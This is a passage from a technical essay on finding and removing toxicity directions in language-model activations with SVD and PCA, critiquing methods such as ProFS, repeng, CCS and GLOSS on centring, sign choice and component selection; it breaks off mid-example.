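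However, ProFS is not fully immune to reversed pairs, because it also uses labels to compute the corpus mean μ, which it projects out before the SVD. The proof in the paper's appendix treats μ as fixed, but reversing a random share q of the pairs puts toxic texts into the "harmless" average and moves it to about μ + qm. If μ = (10, 0), m = (0, 2) and q = 1/2, the estimate becomes (10, 1), which is 5.7 degrees off. Projecting it out removes 1 per cent of the toxic direction's squared length and leaves a tenth of the length of any component along the true μ. The error is probably this small in GPT-2, where Uppaal and colleagues found that the average toxic and average harmless activations point in almost the same direction. It would be larger for a dataset whose two averages differed more.

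The proof also covers only labelling errors in which the two texts of a pair are completely swapped. If neither text is toxic, as in the ProFS pair about a comic duo, the pair adds a row without the concept, whichever order the texts are in.

### Mixing the signs on purpose

Zou and colleagues build reversals into their method. To find directions for what they call functions, such as lying or power-seeking, they apply PCA to

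(−1)ⁱ (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻)

which reverses every second pair, exactly as in the example. If the order of the pairs has nothing to do with their content, the signed differences average out to nearly zero. Centring then has little left to delete, and centred PCA gives almost the same answer as uncentred SVD.

Strictly alternating signs can coincide with a pattern in the data. In the example, they left an average of (0, 2) because the pairs with positive nuisance differences were in the odd positions. Giving each row a random sign avoids such patterns, although the average will usually still differ from zero by chance. With n pairs, the expected squared length of this average is 1/n of the rows' average squared length, or a fifth with 5 pairs and less than 1 per cent with 128.

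For concepts such as truthfulness, Zou and colleagues instead pair examples at random, without using labels. If half the examples have the concept, a quarter of the pairs differ in one direction, a quarter differ in the other, and half do not differ in the concept at all. The average difference along the concept is therefore close to zero, so centring is again harmless. But the pairs that do not differ in the concept halve the mean square along its axis, from 16 to 8 in the example, and unmatched texts also differ more in topic. Zou and colleagues report that random pairs often work well enough, but that pairs with a stronger contrast usually give more consistent results.

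There are also exact ways to get the uncentred answer from software that always centres. One is to include every difference twice, once with each sign, so that the average is exactly zero. Another is to centre each pair on its midpoint, by subtracting (xᵢ⁺ + xᵢ⁻)/2 from both of its activations. This turns the pair into dᵢ/2 and −dᵢ/2. The resulting 2n vectors average to zero and have the second moment

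(1/2n) Σᵢ [ (dᵢ/2)(dᵢ/2)ᵀ + (−dᵢ/2)(−dᵢ/2)ᵀ ] = DᵀD/(4n)

whose eigenvectors are the right singular vectors of D. Subtracting one overall average from all 2n activations is a different procedure. The covariance is then

Cov(midpoints) + DᵀD/(4n)

and the extra term contains everything that distinguishes one pair from another, above all topic. The first principal component of the pooled activations can easily be a topic direction, even if the two texts in every pair match perfectly.

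The signs of the differences must be mixed before the data reach the PCA step. The PCA class in Floyed's *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers* (2024), an adaptation of the representation engineering code, subtracts the average of the vectors it receives and passes the result to the PCA function of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. The class does not change any signs, so if all the differences it receives are toxic minus harmless, it removes the mean difference without an error message. The scikit-learn function also centres the data, which was not obvious from its documentation. In the scikit-learn mailing list thread *unclear help file for sklearn.decomposition.pca* (2017), a user asked about this, and another posted code showing that the function gives the same result as SVD after subtracting the column averages.

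Zou and colleagues say in their appendix that they normalise each difference before PCA, but they don't define the term. If it means scaling each row to length 1, as it usually does, the mean squares in the four-pair example change from 16 and 5 to 0.79 and 0.21. The concept axis's share of the total rises slightly, because the two rows with the largest nuisance differences were also the longest. But normalising does not solve the centring problem. With all four rows in their original order, the variance along the concept axis is only 0.007, so centred PCA still returns the nuisance axis. That variance arises only because scaling shortens the constant shift of 4 more in some rows than in others.

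### The case for the mean difference

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, argue that steering should use the mean difference instead of PCA. They start with an ideal case in which every positive activation equals its negative counterpart plus the same vector v*. The mean difference is then exactly v*. Centred PCA of the differences cannot find a direction, because the differences do not vary. Uncentred SVD, which Im and Li do not consider, would return the direction of v* but not its length.

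Their theorem covers the general case. They look for the one vector v that, when added to each negative activation, brings it closest on average to its positive partner. The mean squared error is

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖dᵢ − v‖² = ‖m − v‖² + trace(C)

The second term does not depend on v, so the minimum is at v = m. This holds for any set of pairs, including sets in which m mostly reflects topic. The theorem identifies the best constant shift between two groups of activations, but it does not show whether that shift changes the model's behaviour in the intended way.

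The criterion also suits steering better than removal. Steering adds the same vector everywhere, so an error measured from a constant shift makes sense. Projection removes a different amount from each activation, depending on how much of the direction it contains. The corresponding error allows each pair its own distance along v:

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖dᵢ − (dᵢ·v)v‖²

The first right singular vector of D minimizes this among all unit vectors. So the mean difference is the best choice for one problem, and uncentred SVD is the best choice for the other. Centred PCA solves neither unless the signs are mixed.

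Im and Li plotted activations from layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model on multiple-choice questions about corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. Each question was followed by the letter of one of two answers. The mean difference separated the positive answers from the negative ones, but the first principal component of the differences did not, because the two groups differed along a direction almost at a right angle to it. The first principal component also steered the model less well than the mean difference did.

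This is good evidence against centred PCA of differences that all have the same orientation. It is weaker evidence against representation engineering, to which Im and Li attribute the method, because their formula leaves out the alternating signs. Centring may also not be the only cause of the result. Two texts that end in different answer letters differ in the letter as well as in the behaviour. If the desired answer is A in some questions and B in others, the letter difference changes sign from pair to pair, like the second coordinate in the four-pair example. If the letter difference is larger than the behavioural difference, even uncentred SVD would put it first, whereas the mean difference would average it out.

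### A fixed positive prompt in repeng

The centring problem is worst when all pairs have the same positive text. A user of Vogel's *repeng* (2024), a library for computing steering vectors, describes such a case in *Two bugs in repeng*. The user wanted a vector for a single concept, so the positive prompt was always "Tell me about oceans." and the negative one varied across a list of baseline words.

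Let p be the activation of the fixed positive prompt, nᵢ that of the i-th negative one, and n̄ the average of the negatives. Then

dᵢ = p − nᵢ

m = p − n̄

dᵢ − m = −(nᵢ − n̄)

Centring removes p, so the principal components are those of the baseline words, and a prompt about mountains would have produced the same direction as the one about oceans. The four-pair example has this structure if p = (4, 0) and the negatives are (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 3) and (0, −3).

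The user's measurements agree with the algebra. The absolute cosine between the direction from repeng and the first principal component of the negatives alone was 1.000 at every layer. When the user split the data in half and computed a direction from each half, the two directions had a cosine of about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with about 0.98 for the mean difference. The report also describes a separate fault that makes the library's vectors vary from run to run.

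This is one user's report, and it doesn't cover pairs in which the positive text varies. The standard example in the library's instructions uses such pairs, contrasting a persona "high on psychedelic drugs" with a sober one across many sentence openings. Centring still removes the average shift, but the strength of the persona can vary between openings, which may leave enough variance for PCA to find it. The user's check is worth repeating in such cases, because a direction that nearly coincides with the first principal component of the negative texts alone probably describes those texts and not the concept.

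### When the average difference is the nuisance

Removing the mean difference is sometimes right. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) finds a direction that separates true from false statements. It uses pairs made from the same text, one with "label: positive" added and the other with "label: negative", and which label is correct varies from pair to pair. The average difference between the two therefore mostly reflects the wording of the labels. CCS removes it by subtracting each label group's average activation from that group's members, and then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation.

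If we ignore the division, the difference between the two adjusted activations is dᵢ − m, so PCA on these differences is centred PCA on the original differences. According to the Alignment Forum post *contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast*, this PCA works almost as well as CCS.

In the four-pair example, the constant 4 now represents the label wording, and truth is on the second axis with a sign that changes between pairs. Centred PCA therefore returns the truth direction, while uncentred SVD returns the wording. The choice between them depends on what is constant across the pairs. Centring would remove most of the toxicity signal from toxic-minus-harmless differences, because toxicity is most of what those pairs share, but it helps with positive-label-minus-negative-label differences, where the shared part is the wording.

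### Which way the direction points

SVD and PCA determine a direction only up to its sign, because v and −v fit the data equally well. The sign doesn't affect removal, since (−v)(−v)ᵀ = vvᵀ. It also doesn't affect an operation that Zou and colleagues call piece-wise, which replaces an activation x with x + sign(x·v)v and so enlarges x's component along v, whether that component is positive or negative. But a detector with the wrong sign would rate harmless text as toxic, and a steering vector with the wrong sign would make the model more toxic instead of less. The signs also need to agree across layers, since a separate SVD at each layer may return v at one and roughly −v at the next.

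Choosing the sign requires labels, even if finding the direction did not. The simplest rule is to choose the sign that makes v·m positive. Zou and colleagues instead compare the scores of labelled examples. In one experiment on truthfulness, they used 25 validation examples to set the sign and choose the layer. Floyed's adaptation of their code counts how often the example with the concept has the highest score in its group and how often it has the lowest, and reverses the direction if the lowest is more common. If the counts are equal, it keeps the sign that PCA returned.

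In the original four-pair example, the vote for the concept axis is unanimous. The vote for the nuisance axis is two against two, a useful sign that the component has no consistent relation to the labels, but the program does not report the tie. Reversing the second and fourth pairs ties the vote for the concept axis too. Uncentred SVD still finds the correct axis, but the labels no longer show which end is toxic. Reversed labels therefore do not affect removal with ProFS, but they could affect steering.

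The majority vote usually succeeds when fewer labels are wrong, provided there are enough pairs. Suppose each label has a 40 per cent chance of being wrong and every correctly labelled pair gives the right sign. The majority is then right only 68 per cent of the time with 5 pairs, the lower end of the range that Zou and colleagues recommend, but almost always right with 500.

The sign ambiguity also affects other methods based on eigenvectors. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà et al., 2025) trains a non-linear classifier to recognise a concept from labelled activations. It then computes the gradient g of the classifier's output, the direction in activation space that raises the output fastest, and takes the leading eigenvectors of the average of ggᵀ. This average is an uncentred second moment, so it is the same for g and −g. The eigenvectors therefore don't show which sign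 corresponds to more of the concept, even though the classifier was trained on labels that mark where the concept is present.

### Projecting out the corpus mean

ProFS has a step that Uppaal and colleagues also call centring, although it uses a different vector and a different operation. The vector is the corpus mean μ, the average harmless activation, and not the mean difference m. The operation is a projection. It replaces D with

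D(I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²)

Subtracting μ from every activation would have no effect, because μ would cancel in each difference. The projection instead removes each row's component along μ. The rest of the mean difference remains, so the SVD that follows is still uncentred.

The purpose is to protect ordinary text. After the projection every row is orthogonal to μ, and so is every singular vector with a non-zero singular value. Let P be the projection onto the directions that ProFS selects and W the matrix of MLP output weights. Then μᵀP = 0, and the edited weights satisfy

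μᵀ(I − P)W = μᵀW

For the same coefficients, the MLP block therefore adds exactly as much along μ as before the edit. But ProFS cannot remove any part of toxicity that lies along μ. If a toxic direction were at 60 degrees to μ, a quarter of its squared length would lie along μ and remain after the edit.

Uppaal and colleagues tested the projection step on GPT-2 medium with 500 pairs. With the projection, the toxicity score was 26.83 per cent and perplexity was 32.50, about 9 per cent above the unedited model's 29.70. Without it, toxicity fell to 9.91 per cent, but perplexity rose to 94.89, more than three times the original. The model edited with the projection continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", while the one edited without it produced "urchin" and an invented Latin name. Another continuation without the projection was a repeated fragment of computer code.

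The lower toxicity score is therefore not evidence of a better edit. A model that produces fragments will produce less content of every kind, including insults. To find out how much of the fall comes from this, one would have to remove μ alone and measure toxicity again. The results also varied more between samples without the projection. Over three random draws of data, the standard deviation of perplexity was 14.51 without the projection and 0.28 with it.

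The ProFS paper is inconsistent about why the step is necessary. Its main text claims that the corpus mean numerically equals the first singular vector of the raw difference matrix D, and refers to an appendix for proof. But the measurements in that appendix are of two other matrices, one with the toxic activations as its rows and one with the harmless activations. In each, the first singular vector almost coincides with the average row. This follows from the identity at the start of this section for any matrix whose average row is long compared with the variation around it. The measurements do not show what the first singular vector of D is.

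A small example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose the harmless activations are (20, 1) and (20, −1), and the toxic ones are (20, 3) and (20, 1). The two averages, (20, 0) and (20, 2), have a cosine of 0.995, and each points in nearly the same direction as the first singular vector of its own matrix. Subtracting each harmless activation from its toxic counterpart gives (0, 2) both times, so the first singular vector of D is nearly at a right angle to the corpus mean.

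The ablation suggests that the leading directions of D contain a good deal of the corpus mean in GPT-2, since leaving the mean in did so much damage to ordinary text. This is plausible because μ is long. In the small example, a toxic text with 10 per cent more of the corpus mean than its harmless partner would differ from it by 2 units along μ, as much as it differs in toxicity. Unequal text lengths alone could cause this difference under mean pooling.

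The published algorithm computes μ from the harmless texts and projects it out. Another appendix, which compares ProFS with DPO, describes a version that discards the first singular vector of D and keeps the next k. The two versions are equivalent only if that vector is the corpus mean. If it is a toxic direction instead, as in the small example, a reimplementation that follows the second version discards the direction that the edit is supposed to remove from the model.

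## Choosing which components to keep

For 500 pairs from GPT-2 medium, SVD returns up to 500 directions, and ProFS removes two of them. Unwanted content stays in the model if too few are removed, and removing the wrong ones makes the model worse at handling harmless text. Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge the limitation that methods based on unsupervised decomposition are highly sensitive to the choice of singular vectors, and a poor choice can drastically reduce a model's capabilities.

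### What a singular value measures

Singular values rank directions by how much the two texts of a pair differ along them, whatever the reason. With m for the mean difference and C for the covariance matrix of the differences, the identity from the previous section gives, for direction vᵢ,

σᵢ²/n = (vᵢ·m)² + vᵢᵀCvᵢ

The first term is the square of the average toxic-minus-harmless difference along vᵢ, and the second is the variance of that difference. A topic that changes at random from pair to pair adds only to the second term, but it can still produce the largest singular value. In the earlier example, with a constant toxic shift of 2 and topic differences of +3 or −3, the two terms add up to 0 + 9 = 9 for the topic direction and 4 + 0 = 4 for the toxic direction.

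Computing the two terms separately would expose the topic in this case, but the test is incomplete because a systematic topic difference also adds to the first term. Toxicity can also contribute mostly to the second term. If a kind of toxicity occurs in only one pair in ten, always with the same strength, nine tenths of its mean square is in the second term.

A component's singular value can be a poor predictor of its effect, as Wang and colleagues showed in BERT experiments published in 2021. They removed one component at a time from the embeddings of Wikipedia comments and counted how many comments a toxicity classifier then labelled toxic. With no components removed, the classifier labelled 1,001 of 2,000 validation comments toxic, 867 of them correctly.

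| Component | Singular value | Comments labelled toxic after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.8 | 217 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 1,290 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 638 |
| 4 | 13.4 | 183 |
| 5 | 13.2 | 1,978 |
| 6 | 10.4 | 1,070 |
| 7 | 8.81 | 800 |
| 8 | 8.45 | 795 |

Removing the fourth component left fewer toxic predictions than removing the first, whose singular value is almost five times as large. The fifth has nearly the same singular value as the fourth, but removing it had the opposite effect.

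These counts measure toxicity only indirectly. The classifier computes w·x + b for an embedding x and labels the comment toxic if the result is positive. Removing v subtracts (w·v)(x·v) from that result. If x·v is similar for all comments, the subtraction mostly shifts the threshold. This probably explains the count of 1,978, since harmless comments can hardly become toxic by losing a component. It may also explain part of the fall to 183. Retraining the classifier on the edited embeddings would show whether they still contain information about toxicity.

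A steep fall in the singular values shows only that a few directions account for most of the differences. Wang and colleagues plotted the singular values and took their steep fall as evidence that a toxic subspace exists, but the mask token that replaced the offensive words in every harmless version could also produce a steep fall.

To choose components, they used a rule that compares two reconstruction errors. Let tᵢ be the component of toxic sentence i along v, and hᵢ that of its masked version. The first error is that of using tᵢv as an estimate of the toxic-minus-masked difference, and it should be small. The second is that of using hᵢv as an estimate of the reverse difference, and it should be large. Written out, most terms cancel:

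(first error)² − (second error)² = Σᵢ hᵢ² − Σᵢ tᵢ²

The rule therefore selects directions along which toxic sentences have larger components than their masked versions. It ranked the first component far ahead of the others, with an error difference of −97.4. The fourth came next at −2.97, and the rest were close to zero or positive. Wang and colleagues computed 32 components and kept seven, because adding more brought negligible benefit. The rule was sufficient for the Wikipedia data. On their two other datasets, it worked only for the first two or three choices, and they selected the rest by trial and error.

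### Token readings at two layers of GPT-2

The top tokens that Uppaal and colleagues list for layer 14 of GPT-2, where two toxic components precede two topical ones, suggest keeping two.

In layer 16, the top tokens suggest using three components. Those of the third component include "genitals", "illegally" and "sexually", and Uppaal and colleagues label it toxic. Only the fourth, with "manually" and "instructions", looks unrelated to toxicity. ProFS uses the same number of components at every layer it edits. With two, it leaves the third component of layer 16 in place, and with three it would also remove the direction for "disclaimer" and "Opinion" from layer 14.

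The labels are a matter of judgement. The top tokens for the third component of layer 16 also include "nearby" and "adjoining", so the component could just as easily represent crime reports as sexual abuse.

### The scree plot and ScreeNot

The classical way to choose the number of components is the scree plot, which Cattell proposed in 1966. A researcher plots the singular values in descending order, looks for the "elbow" after which they level off, and keeps the components before it. Locating the elbow is subjective. The BERT values drop sharply after the first component and again after the third (from 20.0 to 13.4), then flatten after the seventh, so one could defend keeping one, three or seven. Uppaal and colleagues add that the method is known to be inaccurate in high dimensions. One reason is that pure noise also produces a range of singular values in high dimensions, so the curve keeps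 sloping down instead of leveling off.

Uppaal and colleagues chose the number of components with ScreeNot, a method Donoho and colleagues published in 2023, instead of judging it by eye. ScreeNot calculates how many components give the best low-rank approximation to the data, with few assumptions about the noise. Uppaal and colleagues point out that this is a different objective from finding the rank of the toxic subspace. A topic component that stands out clearly from the noise improves the approximation, so ScreeNot's criterion does not exclude it.

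ScreeNot requires an upper bound on the rank. Uppaal and colleagues set it to 10 because they expected only the top few singular vectors to contain toxic information. They ran ScreeNot on each layer with 50 pairs, and it mostly returned ranks of 2 and 3, occasionally 4 or 5. Starting from these values, they chose the final rank by cross-validation, which tests different values on held-out data. They settled on 2 for GPT-2 and 10 for the four larger models (Mistral, a fine-tuned version of Mistral, OPT and GPT-J).

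The value of 10 is twice the highest rank that ScreeNot returned, and it equals the upper bound. If the search also stopped at 10, the best value may be higher. The small sample could explain part of the gap, because 50 pairs may not be enough to distinguish weaker components from noise. The difference in objectives could explain the rest.

Cross-validation is a better way to choose components than the singular values because it measures the edit's effect on the model. But removing a component can also lower the toxicity score by making the model incoherent, as removing the corpus mean did in the ProFS ablation, so the validation must give enough weight to performance on ordinary text.

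### Layers whose top component is not toxic

Keeping the same number of components at every layer assumes that toxic directions come first at every layer. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, tested this with 500 pairs on GPT-2 medium and on Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers. They list the top tokens of the first component for six layers of each model, counting from 0. In Qwen3, layers 7, 21 and 22 gave obscenities, but layers 0, 12 and 27 gave tokens such as "message", "ratified" and "Broadcasting". In GPT-2, layers 3, 13 and 14 gave obscenities, but layers 0, 22 and 23 did not.

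Duan and colleagues multiply the toxic term of the ProFS factor model by a strength that differs between layers. Where the strength is low, noise determines the first component. They say the toxic layers are the middle ones, but the top tokens of layer 12 of Qwen3, a middle layer, are harmless.

There are other possible explanations. Reading a direction through the output vocabulary is least reliable at early layers, so harmless tokens at layer 0 do not rule out a toxic direction. Duan and colleagues also compare the outputs of the MLP blocks, while ProFS compares a layer's sentence embeddings. A block may add nothing toxic to an activation that already contains toxicity from earlier layers. Duan and colleagues also "apply mean-centering" without defining it. If this means subtracting the average row, it removes the average toxic shift, so the first component may be nuisance variation even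 where toxicity is strong. If it means projecting out the corpus mean, it didn't fully work at the last layer of GPT-2, where the top tokens were "and" and "the".

Duan and colleagues propose to pool the layers, on the grounds that toxic directions are shared between them. One of their tests adds 100 times a toxic direction d from layer 20 of Qwen3 to the average activation x of other layers, then reads the result through the vocabulary. Obscenities came top at both layer 0 and layer 27. But the score of token j is

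eⱼ·(x + 100d) = eⱼ·x + 100 eⱼ·d

and with so large a multiplier, the second term can determine the ranking whatever x is. The model never processes the shifted activation, so the test does not show that different layers use the direction in the same way. The similarity between layers is better evidence. The first components of layers 20 and 21 have a cosine close to 1, as do those of layers 13 and 14 in GPT-2. Other layers with toxic first components are less similar, from which Duan and colleagues conclude that there are several shared toxic directions.

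### How GLOSS selects components

Their method, GLOSS (Global Toxic Subspace Suppression), selects components by their tokens and combines them across layers:

1. For each layer, compute the differences between the MLP outputs for toxic and harmless texts, centre them, and keep the first k right singular vectors as candidates.
2. Multiply each candidate by the output embeddings and list its m highest-scoring tokens. Its toxicity score is the share of these tokens that are on a list of bad words.
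3. Compute the mean and standard deviation of all the scores, and keep the candidates that score above the mean plus c standard deviations.
4. Apply PCA to the remaining candidates from all layers, and keep enough components to explain a set share of their variance, which was 75 or 80 per cent in the experiments.

Suppose four of ten candidates score 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and the other six score 0. The mean is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.29. With c = 1 the threshold is 0.49 and three candidates pass, while with c = 2 it is 0.79 and only one passes. Duan and colleagues list thresholds of 1.0 and 2.0, which must be values of c because a score cannot exceed 1. Whatever the scores, c = 1 keeps at most half the candidates and c = 2 keeps at most a fifth. The threshold depends on the model's own scores, so a candidate can pass even when all of them are low.

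The scoring formula uses only the highest-scoring tokens, so a toxic candidate may score zero if SVD happens to return it with the opposite sign. Scoring both ends of the list would avoid this.

The centring problem recurs in the PCA step. High-scoring candidates all point towards obscenities, so subtracting their average would remove what they have in common. The common direction seems to have survived, though, because the final components still have obscenities as their top tokens.

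The resulting subspaces had between 5 dimensions (GPT-J) and 14 (Qwen3-14B), less than 0.5% of the activation space. Duan and colleagues present the obscene top tokens as compelling evidence that GLOSS captures the core of toxicity, but this is circular because they selected the directions for having obscene top tokens. The other tokens are more informative. They include "Males" and "Females" in GPT-J's second direction, "Male" and "female" in Llama-3.1-8B's second, and "biological" in Gemma2-9B's first. Removing these directions could therefore also affect harmless text about sex and gender.

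### GLOSS without the ranking

To test the selection, Duan and colleagues ran GLOSS on six models without the ranking step. They prompted the models with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, and scored the toxicity of the outputs from 0 to 1 with the Detoxify classifier.

| Model | Toxicity, ranked | Toxicity, unranked | Perplexity, ranked | Perplexity, unranked |
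|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.262 | 0.283 | 14.03 | 14.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.253 | 0.298 | 11.38 | 15.24 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.214 | 0.248 | 10.14 | 10.37 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.283 | 0.304 | 14.27 | 14.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.245 | 0.305 | 11.16 | 12.47 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.228 | 0.267 | 17.37 | 17.65 |

Ranking improved both measures on all six models, which is good evidence that it helps. But the unranked version achieved between 67 and 90 per cent of the full method's reduction in toxicity, so most of the effect doesn't depend on the word list. The comparison may also mix two effects, because a more varied set of candidates usually needs more components to reach the same share of variance. The unranked version may therefore have removed a subspace that was larger as well as less toxic.

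A second test removed random subspaces of the same size, orthogonal to the toxic one. Toxicity hardly changed, so the choice of directions matters. Yet perplexity on Qwen3-8B rose from 10.60 in the unedited model to 13.83. This increase is surprisingly large, because 8 random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space contain on average only 0.2 per cent of a vector's squared length.

### What a word list misses

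A list of bad words can be used to identify a direction only if the direction's top tokens are on the list. People often express threats, stereotypes and contempt in ordinary words, so a direction for them could score zero and fall below the threshold however large its singular value. The top tokens are also often word fragments, such as "ucker" or "UCK", which exact matching would miss.

An English list also misses toxic words in other languages. Qwen3 is multilingual, but a direction whose top tokens were Chinese insults would score zero. The results do not show how much this matters. PolygloToxicityPrompts, the second benchmark Duan and colleagues used, covers 17 languages, but they selected only English prompts from it, about 1,500 in total.

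The classifier that evaluates the edited model can have similar blind spots. In one example from Duan and colleagues, the prompt describes a man who "shoved his hand", and the edited Qwen3-4B continued with "into her chest and pulled out a heart". Detoxify gave this a toxicity score of 0.002. A selection rule that removes obscenities can therefore look successful when the classifier mainly detects them.

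Duan and colleagues suggest that other signals, such as classifier scores, could replace the list. Classifier scores would help with implicit toxicity only if the classifier detected it, and they could introduce the dialect and identity biases found in toxicity classifiers. Removing each candidate component separately and having people rate the generated text would be more direct, but it requires a lot of rating when there are several candidates at each of dozens of layers.

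### Components from weights and gradients

Matrices other than activation differences can also yield toxic directions. Lee, Bai and colleagues stacked the 128 MLP output weight vectors closest to their toxicity probe into a matrix and interpreted its first three singular vectors. The weight vectors describe what the model can add to an activation, regardless of how often it does.

Experiments by Duan and colleagues suggest that the selection was too narrow. They looked at the weight vectors with the lowest cosine similarity to a toxicity probe, which earlier work had treated as harmless. When they reversed the sign of these vectors, the top tokens were obscenities. This is expected, because a vector that points away from the probe points towards it when multiplied by a negative coefficient. The coefficients can be strongly negative in Qwen3, but GPT-2's activation function keeps them above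 about −0.17, so the effect is much weaker there. SVD treats w and −w alike, so selecting vectors by the absolute value of the cosine would be an easy way to include both kinds.

Duan and colleagues also switched off the 500 most toxic weight vectors. Toxicity fell by only 0.08 in GPT-2 and 0.04 in Qwen3. They conclude that the remaining vectors can reconstruct toxic content and that an edit must target the whole subspace. The algebra supports this, since deleting one column of a weight matrix leaves the other columns' components along the same direction. However, the test was mild because it removed only about half a per cent of GPT-2 medium's 98,304 such vectors.

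In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply SVD to gradients. They object that activation differences correlate with toxicity labels but don't show how changing the model's activations changes its behaviour. They also object to judging toxicity token by token, because toxic meaning often emerges only from a whole continuation.

Singh and colleagues have the model continue 2,000 prompts. A classifier scores each continuation for toxicity, then rescores it with each token removed or masked in turn. A token counts as toxic if the score drops by at least a set amount without it. For each toxic token y, they compute the gradient of log P(y) with respect to the final hidden activation h, the direction in which a small change to h raises the token's probability fastest. They scale the gradients to length 1, stack them as rows, and keep the first k right singular vectors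 of the resulting matrix.

With the softmax formula from the first section, the gradient is

∇ log P(y) = e_y − Σⱼ P(j)eⱼ

The gradient of a toxic token's log-probability with respect to the final hidden state is the token's output embedding minus the probability-weighted average of all tokens' output embeddings. If a toxic token with the embedding (2, 1) and a harmless one with (0, 1) each have a probability of 1/2, the gradient is (2, 1) − (1, 1) = (1, 0), so the second coordinate, which the two embeddings share, cancels.

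The method needs no harmless partner texts, so it avoids having to match them. The gradient also measures an effect on the output, at least for small changes. But the formula shows that the rows still describe individual tokens, and scoring whole continuations only determines which tokens are included. If a hostile sentence consists of ordinary words, its rows contain the embeddings of ordinary words, and SVD may well rank the more consistent obscenities above them. The subspace also had almost no effect on toxicity in GPT-2 medium, although it worked in three larger models.

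### One toxic direction or several

Some results suggest that a single direction carries most of the toxicity. In the BERT data, the first component accounts for 74 per cent of the sum of the eight squared singular values in the table. Duan and colleagues also changed the signs of the MLP coefficients in Qwen3-0.6B so that the weight vectors' contributions pointed away from a single probe direction, and toxicity fell almost to zero. But they don't report perplexity for this experiment, and such a drastic change could have made the text incoherent.

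Other evidence favours keeping more than one component: the second component at layer 14 of GPT-2, the third at layer 16, the 10 components that cross-validation chose for larger models, and the 5 to 14 dimensions of GLOSS. However, the number of components is not the number of separate kinds of toxicity. Suppose strong obscenities shift activations along (1, 0) and mild ones, equally common, along (0.8, 0.6). The first singular vector lies halfway between the two shifts and accounts for 90 per cent of the squared length of each. The second accounts for the other 10 per cent and contrasts strong obscenities with mild ones, because their shifts have opposite signs along it. The second component at layer 14 could be a contrast of this kind, since its top tokens include "damn", "really" and "kinda".

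Pooling across layers can also inflate the number of dimensions. If each layer had a single toxic direction, and that direction rotated gradually from layer to layer, GLOSS would need several dimensions to cover all the layers.

The case for keeping more than one direction is strongest when their tokens differ in subject as well as intensity. Sexual terms are prominent, separately from general profanity, in the third component at layer 16 of GPT-2 and in one of the first two GLOSS directions of several models. None of the published token lists shows a component for threats or hostile claims about groups, but selecting components with a list of bad words would probably have discarded any such component.

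## How sample size and noise limit the recovered subspace

Even with the right number of components, SVD recovers the concept subspace only approximately, because every row of the difference matrix contains noise as well as the concept. A second sample of pairs has different noise, so it gives different directions. How much the directions differ depends mainly on the number of pairs, the number of dimensions and the strength of the concept relative to the noise.

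### Principal angles

The overlap between an estimated direction and the true one is the squared cosine of the angle between them. Planes are harder to compare because the same plane has many possible bases, so two matrices of basis vectors can differ a great deal even when they span the same subspace. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) calls this rotational ambiguity.

Principal angles solve this problem. Let the columns of V be an orthonormal basis of the true k-dimensional subspace and the columns of V̂ a basis of the estimated one. The singular values of V̂ᵀV lie between 0 and 1, and the principal angles θ₁ ≤ … ≤ θₖ are the angles with these cosines:

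cos θᵢ = σᵢ(V̂ᵀV)

*Nonlinear compressive reduced basis approximation* (2026) describes the smallest principal angle between two subspaces as a measure of their closest alignment and the largest as a measure of their worst misalignment. For example, if one plane is spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and another by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6), then V̂ᵀV = diag(1, 0.8). The angles are therefore 0 degrees, for the direction the planes share, and about 37 degrees, for the direction in which they differ.

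Rotating the basis of the first plane by 45 degrees within the plane gives new basis vectors that each have a cosine of only ±0.71 with each old one. The plane is unchanged, so both singular values of V̂ᵀV are 1 and both principal angles are 0.

The largest angle matters most for removal. If P and P̂ are the projections onto the true and the estimated subspace, then

‖P̂ − P‖ = sin θₖ

where ‖·‖ is the operator norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. If the sine is 0.6, there is an activation of length 1 for which removing the estimated subspace and removing the true one give results 0.6 apart.

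### The Davis–Kahan and Wedin theorems

Two classical theorems bound these angles from above. Davis and Kahan's theorem of 1970 applies to symmetric matrices, such as the second moment DᵀD/n. *Community Detection from Aggregated Relational Data* (2026) describes Wedin's theorem of 1972 as the analogue for rectangular matrices, so Wedin's theorem applies to the difference matrix D itself. In both theorems, the error is at most a constant times the size of the noise divided by a gap between eigenvalues or singular values.

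Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that needs only the gaps of the true matrix. Let S be the true symmetric matrix, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and Ŝ its estimate from a sample. The angle θ between their j-th eigenvectors satisfies

sin θ ≤ 2‖Ŝ − S‖ / min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁)

For j = 1, only the gap λ₁ − λ₂ matters. For the subspace spanned by the first k eigenvectors, the denominator is λₖ − λₖ₊₁ and the numerator is multiplied by √k.

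For Wedin's theorem, write D as a signal with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … plus a noise matrix E. A convenient form in *Spectral Methods for Data Science* implies

‖P̂ − P‖ ≤ 2‖E‖ / (σₖ − σₖ₊₁)

provided that ‖E‖, the largest singular value of the noise, is less than about 29 per cent of the gap. If the signal has exactly k directions, σₖ₊₁ is zero and the denominator is simply σₖ, the smallest singular value that the researcher keeps.

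### Why similar components rotate

The denominators show why two components with similar singular values are hard to separate. Suppose the true second moment is diag(10.1, 9.9, 1), and sampling noise changes its upper left block from

[10.1, 0; 0, 9.9] to [10, 0.1; 0.1, 10]

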